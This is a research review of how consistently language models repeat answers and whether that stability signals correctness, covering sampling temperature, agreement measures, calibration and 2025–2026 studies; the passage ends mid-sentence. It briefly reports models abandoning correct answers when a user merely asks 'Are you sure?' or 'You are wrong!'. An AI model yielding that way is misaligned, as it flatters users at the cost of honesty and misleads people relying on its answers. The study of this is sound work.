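# Making language models' answers stable when right and unstable when wrong: prompting and training

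## The goal and the terms needed to state it

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and most choose their words partly at random. A model may therefore give different answers when asked the same question twice. Its answer may also change if someone rewords the question or follows up with "Are you sure?" Answer stability is the extent to which a model gives the same answer in all these cases. Developers often want stability for its own sake. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) points out that in many countries, a company whose chatbot gives different answers to customers with identical questions may face legal claims. This report examines a more selective goal, which is for answers to stay the same when they are right and change when they are wrong, so that a person who sees an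 answer stay the same has some reason to believe it.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which planet has the most known moons. The right answer is Saturn. The ten responses could fall out in four ways (the counts are invented):

| Ten responses | Stability | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn 10 | stable | right |
| Jupiter 10 | stable | wrong |
| Saturn 5, Jupiter 3, Uranus 2 | unstable | right |
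| Jupiter 4, Saturn 3, Uranus 2, Neptune 1 | unstable | wrong |

Each row is an answer distribution, which is the share of a model's sampled responses that goes to each distinct answer. Different wordings of one answer are counted together. The fourfold division comes from Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM Research Brazil, who asked multiple-choice questions ten times each. They counted a question as stable when at least nine of the ten responses named the same choice. They calculated that a guesser needs a success rate of about 0.99 to pass that test reliably. They thought requiring six matches out of ten was too lax, since a rate of 0.93 would be enough, and requiring ten out of ten was excessive, since it would take a rate above 0.9999.

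In the table's terms, the goal is for every question to be either stable and right or unstable and wrong. A stable error is a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time. The case where the right answer, Saturn, is the most common but not the majority answer is less dangerous than a stable error. It is still a failure, because a person who asks only once has an even chance of getting a false answer.

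The goal is appealing for users who cannot check answers, because asking again takes little effort and no expertise. A changed answer warns them of a possible error, but if most errors are stable, asking again repeats the error and seems to confirm it. *Consistency in Language Models*, a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), lists this warning among the few advantages of inconsistency, because conflicting outputs can prompt people to rely less on the model and look for verification elsewhere.

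Stable errors are also harder for the model itself to fix. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that an unstable mistake suggests latent knowledge, which a second attempt or a self-check might bring out, whereas a stable one belongs to a settled pattern of reasoning. The paper still ranks stability as more valuable overall because a separate verifier can correct the errors. That is fair where a verifier exists, but the user considered here does not have one.

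Stability alone is also not an adequate target. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) describes a compressed model that answered six times that the largest planet is the sun. The uncompressed original had varied between Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. Compression made the model more stable on this question and removed the variation that had been the only sign of a problem.

### Sampling, temperature and three tests of stability

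A model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program divides the scores by T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

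If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, their probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so the output is deterministic, at least in theory. Perfect repetition at temperature zero is therefore no evidence that a model has relevant information, because a model with none would also repeat its answer.

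Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and many different chains can end in the same answer, so the answer distribution can't be read off a single softmax step and in practice has to be estimated by sampling. Users of the newest commercial models can also no longer set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a documentation page for web developers, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject a request that contains a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting, as does DeepSeek when it is reasoning. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists the sampling settings as removed in Claude Sonnet 5. Anyone who tests these models for stability therefore has to accept the spread of answers that the provider's settings produce, or use a model that still allows the temperature to be changed.

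Repetition, the test used so far, sends the same prompt several times, while rewording changes the prompt but keeps its meaning. Novikova and colleagues call these output-based and input-based sampling, and they warn that repetition at a high temperature can exaggerate a model's inconsistency by making it produce tokens it would normally avoid. With rewording, the tester has to assume that the meaning stayed the same. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, avoided this problem for models that read images by having a program draw the same data as a chart in eight visual styles, so the correct answer could not change. They ran the models at temperature zero, which left the visual style as the only source of variation. On 59% to 73% of the questions, depending on the model, the eight answers were not all the same.

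When a user challenges an answer, that answer is already part of the model's input, so the model's two responses are not independent samples. A tester therefore counts how many right answers the model abandons and how many wrong ones it corrects. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) followed each initial answer to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions with "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" or a request for a confidence from 1 to 100, each in a separate conversation. None of these follow-ups contains any information about the question. Giving up a right answer in response to one of them is unsupported yielding. Rational updating is replacing a wrong answer with the right one after receiving relevant evidence.

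### Who has asked for it

In February 2026, Saadat and Nemzer of TELUS Digital wrote that a model should, when challenged, be "steadfast when it is correct" and "appropriately open to self-correction when it is wrong". They hope for a future model trained so that it "only changes its answer when the original was wrong", and they recommend rewarding models both for keeping right answers and for correcting wrong ones. The four models they tested differed widely in how close they came to this goal, and some gave up large numbers of right answers.

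*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) states the goal for repeated sampling. They write that agreement among samples is informative when "correct answers form one concentrated semantic cluster and incorrect answers are dispersed", and they train models to produce this pattern by rewarding agreement among correct responses and disagreement among incorrect ones.

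These goals differ slightly. Under a challenge, the model should ideally replace a wrong answer with the right one, which leaves the user better informed. If its wrong answers only vary under repeated sampling, as they ideally should, the user learns that the answer is doubtful but not what the right answer is.

Although the IBM study uses four cells, its closing section does not state the goal. There, Pinhanez and colleagues report how often models answer consistently (small ones do so on roughly half to 85% of questions) and how accurate the consistent answers are, and they call for more efficient ways to detect consistency. An extended version, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. The best quadrant of its chart, labelled "useful", holds models that are often consistent and usually right when they are, so stable errors count against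 a model. The paper also describes a procedure in which the model declines any question it cannot answer consistently, but its conclusion does not ask for wrong answers to vary.

### Measuring agreement

The agreement rate is the chance that two independently sampled responses to one question give the same answer. If answer a has share P(a), both responses land on it with probability P(a)², so the rate is

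A = Σ P(a)²

with the sum taken over all distinct answers. For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 this comes to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A tester who has only ten responses does not know the true shares and should count matching pairs instead. Five Saturns, three Jupiters and two Uranuses make 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 matching pairs out of 45, or 0.31. (Squaring the observed shares would give 0.38 again, which is too high as an estimate because it lets each response agree with itself.)

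Some papers report the share of the most common answer, which is simpler. But Khanbayov and Kurban prove that, for any finite sample size, this measure overstates the true top share on average unless the model always gives one answer. For example, suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If we sample it twice, the answers match half the time, so the measured top share is 1. Otherwise it is 0.5. The average is 0.75, while the true top share is 0.5.

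Neither number depends on what the right answer is. Agreement is the share of the most common answer, while correctness depends on which answer that is. Khanbayov and Kurban show when agreement is high enough to guarantee correctness. If no single wrong answer ever takes more than 1/L of the total share that goes to wrong answers, then a top share above 1/L guarantees that the top answer is right. For example, if errors always spread evenly over three wrong answers, L is 3 and any top share above a third is enough. If all errors fall on the same wrong answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees anything. On the chart questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which would put the threshold at about 67% to 75%. Estimating L requires an answer key, so a user cannot do it on the spot. Still, the result explains why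 the goal has two halves, because agreement is useful evidence of correctness only when wrong answers are scattered.

A majority vote, which many papers call self-consistency, samples several responses and takes the most common answer. The winner needs only a plurality, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. In the last row of the table, Jupiter would win with four responses out of ten. The method rests on the intuition that independent attempts converge on a correct answer while errors are more random, which assumes that models already behave more or less as the goal requires. Zhang and colleagues object that wrong answers can agree just as strongly as right ones, and they call agreement "graded evidence, not certification".

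Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. In the procedure that Yu and colleagues follow, a judge (often another model) goes through the responses in order and puts each into the first group whose first member means the same thing, or starts a new group. "Saturn" and "It's Saturn, by a wide margin" go together. If group m contains a share P(m) of the responses, then

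SE = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

The value is zero when all responses agree. For shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is 1.03 (with natural logarithms), and for ten responses with ten different meanings it is 2.30. Yu and colleagues convert it into a confidence between 0 and 1 by taking exp(−SE), which turns 1.03 into 0.36. The agreement rate for the same shares was 0.38, so the two scales are close but not interchangeable.

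### Measuring whether agreement means anything

Once each answer has a confidence score, whether from agreement or from any other source, two further measures compare the scores with the facts. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of answers held with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compute it by sorting answers into ten equal-width confidence bins and averaging the gaps:

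ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and n the total. Say a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 0.9 and it gets 80% right, and on the other 40 its average confidence is 0.5 and it gets half right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Lower is better.

AUROC is the probability that a correctly answered question gets a higher confidence score than a wrongly answered one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

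A model can score well on ECE and badly on AUROC. If it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. AUROC is closer to the goal because, with stability as the score, it reaches 1 only if every right answer is more stable than every wrong one. A wrong answer given ten times out of ten lowers AUROC because no right answer can be more stable.

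### What a model has to go on

All of these measures use an answer key, which the model does not have when it answers. This is the central difficulty with the goal. Without the key, the model cannot base its behavior on whether it is actually right. It can only act on its credence, which is the probability that an answer is correct based on the information the model has.

Suppose a question has three candidate answers, and the model's information supports credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in them. If the model always gives the top answer, it is right 60% of the time on questions like this one, but its agreement rate is 1, which makes it look certain. If it instead samples answers in proportion to credence, it gives the top answer with probability 0.6, and that answer is right with probability 0.6. The same holds for the other answers with their own credences, so the accuracy of a single response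 is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. The agreement rate is the same sum.

| How the model answers | Accuracy of one response | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top answer | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| In proportion to credence, sharpened by a temperature of 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| In proportion to credence | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Under proportional sampling, agreement is a reliable measure of accuracy, but any single answer is 14 percentage points less likely to be correct. The middle row is a compromise, but agreement rises faster than accuracy and so starts to overstate how accurate the model is.

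The equality of 0.46 and 0.46 is an instance of a general theorem. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that in some experiments differed only in their random seeds. They found that the rate at which two such networks disagreed on unlabelled images was close to their error rate, and proved that the two rates are equal on average whenever the pooled predictions of many such networks are calibrated. Their randomness came from training rather than from sampling one model, but the same algebra applies. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) restates the theorem in probabilistic terms and observes that estimating the error "seemingly" requires no labels. However, the estimate can be off by as much as the calibration error, and measuring that requires labels.

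A majority vote can recover the lost accuracy. With enough samples, the top answer almost always wins and the vote is right 60% of the time. This takes more than ten samples. With ties broken at random, a vote over three samples is right 49% of the time and a vote over ten about 55%. Most users ask only once, and the answer they get is right 46% of the time.

The accuracy lost by proportional sampling also depends on the credences. With two candidates at 0.95 and 0.05, proportional sampling is right 90.5% of the time, compared with 95% for always giving the top answer. With two candidates at 0.5 each, sampling loses no accuracy because neither answer is more likely to be right. Sampling loses more accuracy between these extremes, where a model might do better to give its top answer and state a confidence such as 60%.

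Even a model that accepts this tradeoff could not fully meet the goal. For example, a model might have a calibrated credence of 0.95 in its top answer on half of all questions and 0.55 on the other half. Its top answers would be right 75% of the time. The best it could do is to be more stable on every 0.95 question than on any 0.55 question. Stability would then predict whether the top answer is right with an AUROC of only 0.77, because a tenth of the errors are on 0.95 questions and more than a third of the right answers are on 0.55 questions. The errors on 0.95 questions would be stable or nearly so, and no rule for when to vary answers could pick them out unless the model first got better information.

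## How well stability tracks correctness in models today

In most studies from 2025 and 2026, answers that a model repeats are right more often than answers that vary, so current models already meet part of the goal. They fall short mainly when they are wrong, and several of the larger models tested so far repeat most of their wrong answers about as consistently as their right ones.

### Ten repetitions of one question

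The fullest counts come from a September 2025 study by Pinhanez and colleagues, who labelled a question SURE if it passed their nine-out-of-ten test. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Redux, which covers general knowledge, and MedQA, which has 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They ran each model at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and prompted it to give the letter first, so it did no written reasoning before answering. They counted an UNSURE question as right if the correct choice was among the most common answers.

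These are some of the MMLU-Redux results, as percentages of all questions. The last column is calculated from the others. "Instruct" marks a version that the developer trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Temperature | SURE, right | SURE, wrong | UNSURE, right | UNSURE, wrong | Share of errors that are stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 43 | 10 | 18 | 29 | 26% |
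| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 10 | 1 | 47 | 43 | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 0.3 | 58 | 22 | 7 | 14 | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 1.0 | 43 | 7 | 21 | 29 | 19% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 78 | 16 | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 1.0 | 77 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 59% |

(The published table has 104% where the first row has 10. The other three cells add up to 90%, so 10% must be meant.)

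At a temperature of 1.0, Llama-3-8B-instruct was wrong on 36% of the questions, but it made stable errors on only 7% of them, so someone who asked again would usually have seen a wrong answer change. Llama-3.3-70B was wrong on only 20% of the questions, but it made stable errors on 16%. The larger model therefore made fewer errors but more stable ones. Its SURE answers were right 83% of the time, compared with 80.5% for any single response, so ten identical answers were hardly better evidence than one. For the smaller model the figures were 86% and 62%, so ten identical answers were better evidence than one.

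Raising the temperature made SURE answers more reliable on MMLU-Redux. The share of them that were right rose from 73% to 86% for Llama-3-8B-instruct and from 81% to 94% for the plain Llama-3-8B. But the share of questions that were SURE fell from 79% to 50% for the instruct version, from 53% to 11% for the plain one, and from 69% to 32% on average across the nine small models. Single responses also became less accurate, most of all for the plain Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy dropped from 59% to 43%.

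The temperature formula explains most of this. Suppose a model splits its answers 62 to 38 between two choices at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.3, the split becomes 84 to 16, so the model passes the nine-out-of-ten test about half the time. A low temperature makes a mild preference look like certainty. At a higher temperature, only strong preferences pass, but raising the temperature adds no information about which preferences are correct.

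On MedQA, the stricter cutoff did not help most models. IBM's Granite-3.2-8b-instruct was SURE on 74% of the questions at a cutoff of 0.3 and on 36% at 1.0, and the share of its SURE answers that were right fell from 41% to 32%, below the 38% accuracy of its single responses. Only some of the best models improved. For Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which was trained on medical data, the share of SURE answers that were right rose from 74% to 79%. The results for the weakest models may partly reflect malformed output. Llama 1 7B was never right when SURE, although a model that always picked the same letter would be right about a fifth of the time.

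### Errors that survive repetition

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that larger models made far fewer unstable errors on questions with free-text answers, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. When a model's response at temperature zero was wrong, they drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as stable only if all 16 responses meant the same thing, as judged by an automatic test of mutual entailment.

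Tan and colleagues don't determine the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. One plausible explanation is that larger models' answers vary less. When a small model gives varying answers to a question, a larger one may consistently give the right answer or the same wrong one. Both outcomes remove an unstable error, but the second adds a stable one, which would offset the stable errors that the larger model corrects.

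They then tested how well various detectors separate right answers from each type of error. The ranges below cover four models and both datasets.

| Detector | AUROC, stable errors | AUROC, unstable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to its own response | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its response is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
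| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy fails on stable errors almost by definition, since it is zero for all of them. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those methods don't depend on agreement between samples. The probe is a small neural network that learns to predict errors from the model's activations. The researchers trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. Even with access to the activations, stable errors were harder to tell from right answers than other errors were.

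A second model helped because the two models' stable errors rarely coincided. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. The combined detector passes the first model's response through the second model, probes the activations of both, and takes a weighted average of the two scores. Even a verifier with 3 billion parameters improved the result somewhat. The method requires labelled training examples and access to activations, so ordinary users of commercial chatbots cannot apply it.

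Such a user could still compare two chatbots' answers, but there is evidence that this is a weaker check than the 9.6% suggests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four choices. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on 10 of 14 questions, or 71%, against 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which was not significantly different from chance. These percentages leave out every question that either model got right, so they are bound to be higher than Tan and colleagues' figure, and with only three wrong choices, coincidences are common. But both models gave most of the shared wrong answers consistently when asked repeatedly.

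For Ding's main data, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 responses per question from GPT-4.1 family models at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level on 62% of the results, and 36% of those answers were wrong, although the two models' majority votes were about equally accurate overall. Some of the answer keys look mistaken, which would inflate both models' error rates.

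Drawing more samples would not expose most of these errors. Zhang and colleagues (September 1, 2026) reused Ding's data to estimate how much of the agreement in wrong majority votes comes from a fixed preference for one wrong answer. For each question, they estimated the model's preferences from other runs, simulated independent votes with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers. Differences between runs could account for the rest. In five open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B, fixed preferences reproduced essentially all of the agreement. More samples from such a model give a better estimate of its preference for the wrong answer.

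### Changing the context

If repeating a question only confirms which answer a model prefers, changing the prompt might still change that answer. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested this in *Is This Your Final Answer?* by adding sentences that are on topic but irrelevant to the answer. For example, before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they put a sentence saying that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They drew 30 responses with such additions and 30 without, and measured how far the answer distribution moved. Their score, called cross-contextual consistency, is higher when the distribution moves less.

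The paper, from August 2026, compares this score with three others on six benchmarks, averaged over 16 models. Cross-contextual consistency predicted correctness best on all six, though often by a small margin over plain repetition:

| Benchmark | Plain repetition (AUROC) | Paraphrasing | Added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
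| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| FActScore (facts in long texts) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| High-school statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Calibration improved more than ranking on SimpleQA, where the expected calibration error fell from 0.39 with plain repetition to 0.17. Paraphrasing did worst of the three, and Wu and colleagues suspect this is because the model rewriting a question sometimes changes its meaning.

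Within the Llama and Mistral families, the link between this score and correctness was generally stronger in larger models. Those models are usually more accurate, so more of their stable answers are right. Ding's result for GPT-4.1 differs because that model agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini did without being more accurate on these questions, so the extra agreement was misleading.

Even so, many wrong answers stayed the same when context was added. Wu and colleagues label a question "biased" when models do worse than the median on it but their answers change less than the median, and they found a sizeable cluster of these among the statistics questions. They interpret them as shared misconceptions. This may be true of many of them, but the score only compares the distributions of answers with and without the extra sentence, so a model whose guesses were scattered in the same way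 both times would also count as consistent.

How much the prompt has to change is unclear. In 2025, Wolfram and Schein found in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* that GPT-4o made the same mistakes regardless of a question's exact phrasing or language, but often gave inconsistent answers to substantially different prompts that relied on the same information. For multiple-choice questions, reordering the choices may be enough. When Ding shuffled the choices on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content in every order on 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. Agreement on a letter therefore comes partly from a preference for a position in the list. The IBM study also counted answers by letter, so some of its SURE answers might have changed if the choices had been reordered.

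*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, March 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 selected genes from a fixed table of statistical results, running each prompt ten times. When asked for the top 20 borderline genes, each model returned the same list every time. Overlap with the correct list (genes on both lists divided by genes on either) was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude. But two prompts with slightly different emphasis gave Gemini lists that overlapped by only 0.08. The study used a single dataset, and Claude also scored zero on a simple filter by one column, which may point to a problem with how it received the table.

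### Repeatable and random error

A small number of stable errors can coexist with many unstable ones, so it helps to measure how much of a model's total error each contributes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the repeatable part of a model's error, the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the spread of individual answers around that average. The paper's "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its errors are entirely random.

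Squared error is easy to split into bias and variance. Each response is written as a row of numbers, with a 1 for the answer given and a 0 for every other answer. The average of the rows is the answer distribution, and the variance is 1 − A, where A is the agreement rate. On the question about the planet with the most known moons, ten answers of Jupiter give a total error of 2, all of it bias. Four Jupiters, three Saturns, two Uranuses and one Neptune give a total error of 1.4, of which 0.7 is bias and 0.7 is variance. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version, and they report that squared error leads to the same qualitative results.

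In their January 2026 paper, they tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark from which MMLU-Redux derives. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, a proxy for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more repeatable with size, while on the hardest ones the random share of errors stayed level or rose, though that trend is noisy. The goal is for remaining errors to be random, so larger models moved away from it on easy questions, where people are least likely to check the answers.

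This also makes the rise in stable errors on SciQ and TriviaQA less puzzling. Their questions are short and need little reasoning, and they probably resemble the easy end of the Qwen3 comparison more than the hard end.

Longer reasoning went with more random error in all three frontier models tested, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. Harder questions take longer to reason about, but the pattern also held among responses to the same question. A clearly larger share of the error was random in the longer half of responses than in the shorter half, with nearly the same accuracy. Averaging several responses from o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of responses but did not change bias, so a majority vote cannot remove a stable error.

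*Wrong and More Confident* (July 2026) reports similar evidence from a graduate economics exam. Researchers inserted a misleading passage into exam tasks and posed them in five waves. With the passage present, models without a reasoning mode gave the same diverted answer more consistently. Models that reason by default became less consistent, by 0.015 on the study's consistency score, which is a tiny change but in the desired direction.

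### Agents, and whether difficulty explains the link

Models are both more accurate and more stable on easy questions. Difficulty alone could therefore make stability correlate with correctness, even if stable answers were no more likely to be right among equally hard questions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested this with agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 200 questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Every question required combining facts from several paragraphs, which the agent could search and retrieve.

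Mehta called a task consistent if the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. This only approximates answer stability, since an agent can reach the same answer by different routes. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on consistent tasks and 41% to 65% on inconsistent ones. Mehta then grouped the tasks by the four models' average success rate. The table gives the accuracy on consistent tasks minus that on inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

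| Questions | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | +17.6 | +32.8 | +26.1 | +45.3 |
| Easy (132) | +11.2 | +6.8 | −0.5 | +16.5 |
| Medium (32) | +6.7 | +15.0 | +6.4 | +34.3 |
| Hard (36) | −5.6 | +8.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| Hard, lenient scoring | +8.9 | +16.1 | +9.7 | +11.5 |

The link remains, but most of the gaps shrink considerably. With difficulty controlled for as a continuous variable, the correlation between accuracy and the number of action sequences was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and indistinguishable from zero for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to how little its performance varied, since it was consistent and right on 68% of the tasks. The control may also be too strict, because each model's own successes helped determine which questions counted as hard.

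On the hard questions, models answered consistently in 61 cases, and the scoring marked 52 of them wrong. One person judged about 30% of those 52 to be right answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves roughly 36 real errors, or about 60% of the consistent cases. A high error rate is partly to be expected, since a question counted as hard only if the models usually failed it. Still, the result shows that consistency gives little reassurance that an answer is right once a question is known to be hard.

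Users can rarely judge how hard a question is, so unstable answers are a useful warning even if the instability reflects only the question's difficulty. Mehta's filtering results support this for three of the models. When the system answered only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose from between 74% and 82% for a single run to 87% or 88%, but 38% to 46% of the questions went unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same filter raised accuracy by only about one point.

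A clinical study appears to find the opposite. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, report that more consistent models are more prone to medical mistakes. They measured consistency by testing whether a model accepts its own work. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new version. They ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Separately, they counted how often each model reproduced mistakes from a physician-validated collection.

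Mancoridis and Hitzig found that higher consistency was associated with more mistakes across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept, even after they controlled for accuracy on MedQA (p = 0.036). On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, an increase of 0.1 in consistency corresponded to about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. But when they compared concepts within the same model, consistency did not predict mistakes (p = 0.66). The finding therefore rests on differences among ten models, which differ in many other ways, and it weakened substantially without one of the 12 tests. The paper also acknowledges that a model that tends to approve of anything would score as consistent. The study is a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency, but it provides little evidence about whether a repeated answer from a given model is more likely to be right.

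### Results from September to November 2026

Most of the evidence on the newest models comes from tests that had other purposes and few repetitions. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a benchmark of questions that are easy for people, reports how many questions a model answers correctly at least once and how many it answers correctly every time. At its highest reasoning effort, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 100% of questions correctly at least once and 74% every time. At low effort, it answered 66% correctly every time. Effort made a much larger difference for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which answered 68% correctly every time at its highest effort and 35% at low effort, though it still answered over 99% correctly at least once. The models almost never got one of these questions wrong every time, so their wrong answers were unstable, as desired, but many of their right answers were unstable too.

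In scientific judgments, by contrast, models can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. *NIBench* (2026), also from November, had agents assess claims about brain-imaging data in three runs each. Claude Opus 5.5 called one claim supported in all three runs, although the statistical evidence was compatible with no effect. GPT-6 Astra called another claim undetermined in all three, although its own 95% confidence interval lay entirely on one side of no effect. The two models erred in opposite directions, and repeating the assessment revealed neither error.

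A more stable system can be less trustworthy. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (September 2026), a study of legal documents, a system called Jev gave the same label every time on 84 of 93 items, and Anthropic's Sonnet on 76. But 17 of Jev's 84 repeated labels were wrong, compared with six of Sonnet's 76. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026) used models to grade research submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. The researchers chose GPT-6 Astra as their grader partly because of this stability, but they also checked its judgments against criticisms from experts.

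Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right, show a similar link. *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (October 2026) ran each question 20 times and measured how concentrated the final answers were. With the model and dataset held fixed, each 0.1 increase in concentration was associated with 39% higher odds of a correct answer. Stable errors made up 13.4% of all errors, far below the 80% for Llama-3.3-70B in the IBM study, though the models, questions and criteria all differed. For nearly all of the diffusion models' stable errors, all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer.

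A few runs close together can also give a false impression of stability. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), researchers gave models 30 engineering problems with a flaw that made them unsolvable. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs on September 29 and 30, but only 12 in another run that began late on September 30. Sonnet 5.5 rejected 27 to 29 in every run. The researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the service or whether Opus 5 varied more than the first three runs had shown.

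## Why pretraining ties answer frequency to correctness and later training weakens the tie

Developers build most chatbots in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by training it to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, they train the base model further to follow instructions, write responses that people prefer, or solve problems with checkable answers. In the IBM study, stable errors made up a much larger share of all errors for the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B than for the base version. The different training objectives of the two stages may explain much of that gap.

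### How predicting text could produce calibration

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its log loss. For each token of the training text, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The loss on a passage is the sum of its token losses, which equals −log of the probability the model gave to the passage. This loss is large when the model gave the actual text a very low probability.

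In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this objective also calibrates how often a base model gives each answer, although nobody trains it for that. They sample 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and group them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They then treat the model as a classifier, with the distribution of answers across the groups as its output and the share of the most common answer as its confidence.

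Suppose the top answer is right on only 60% of the questions where it has a share of 70%. A simple adjustment would then lower the loss. On those questions, multiply the probability of every wording of it by 0.64 and rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. The share falls to 60%, and the part of the loss that depends on it falls from

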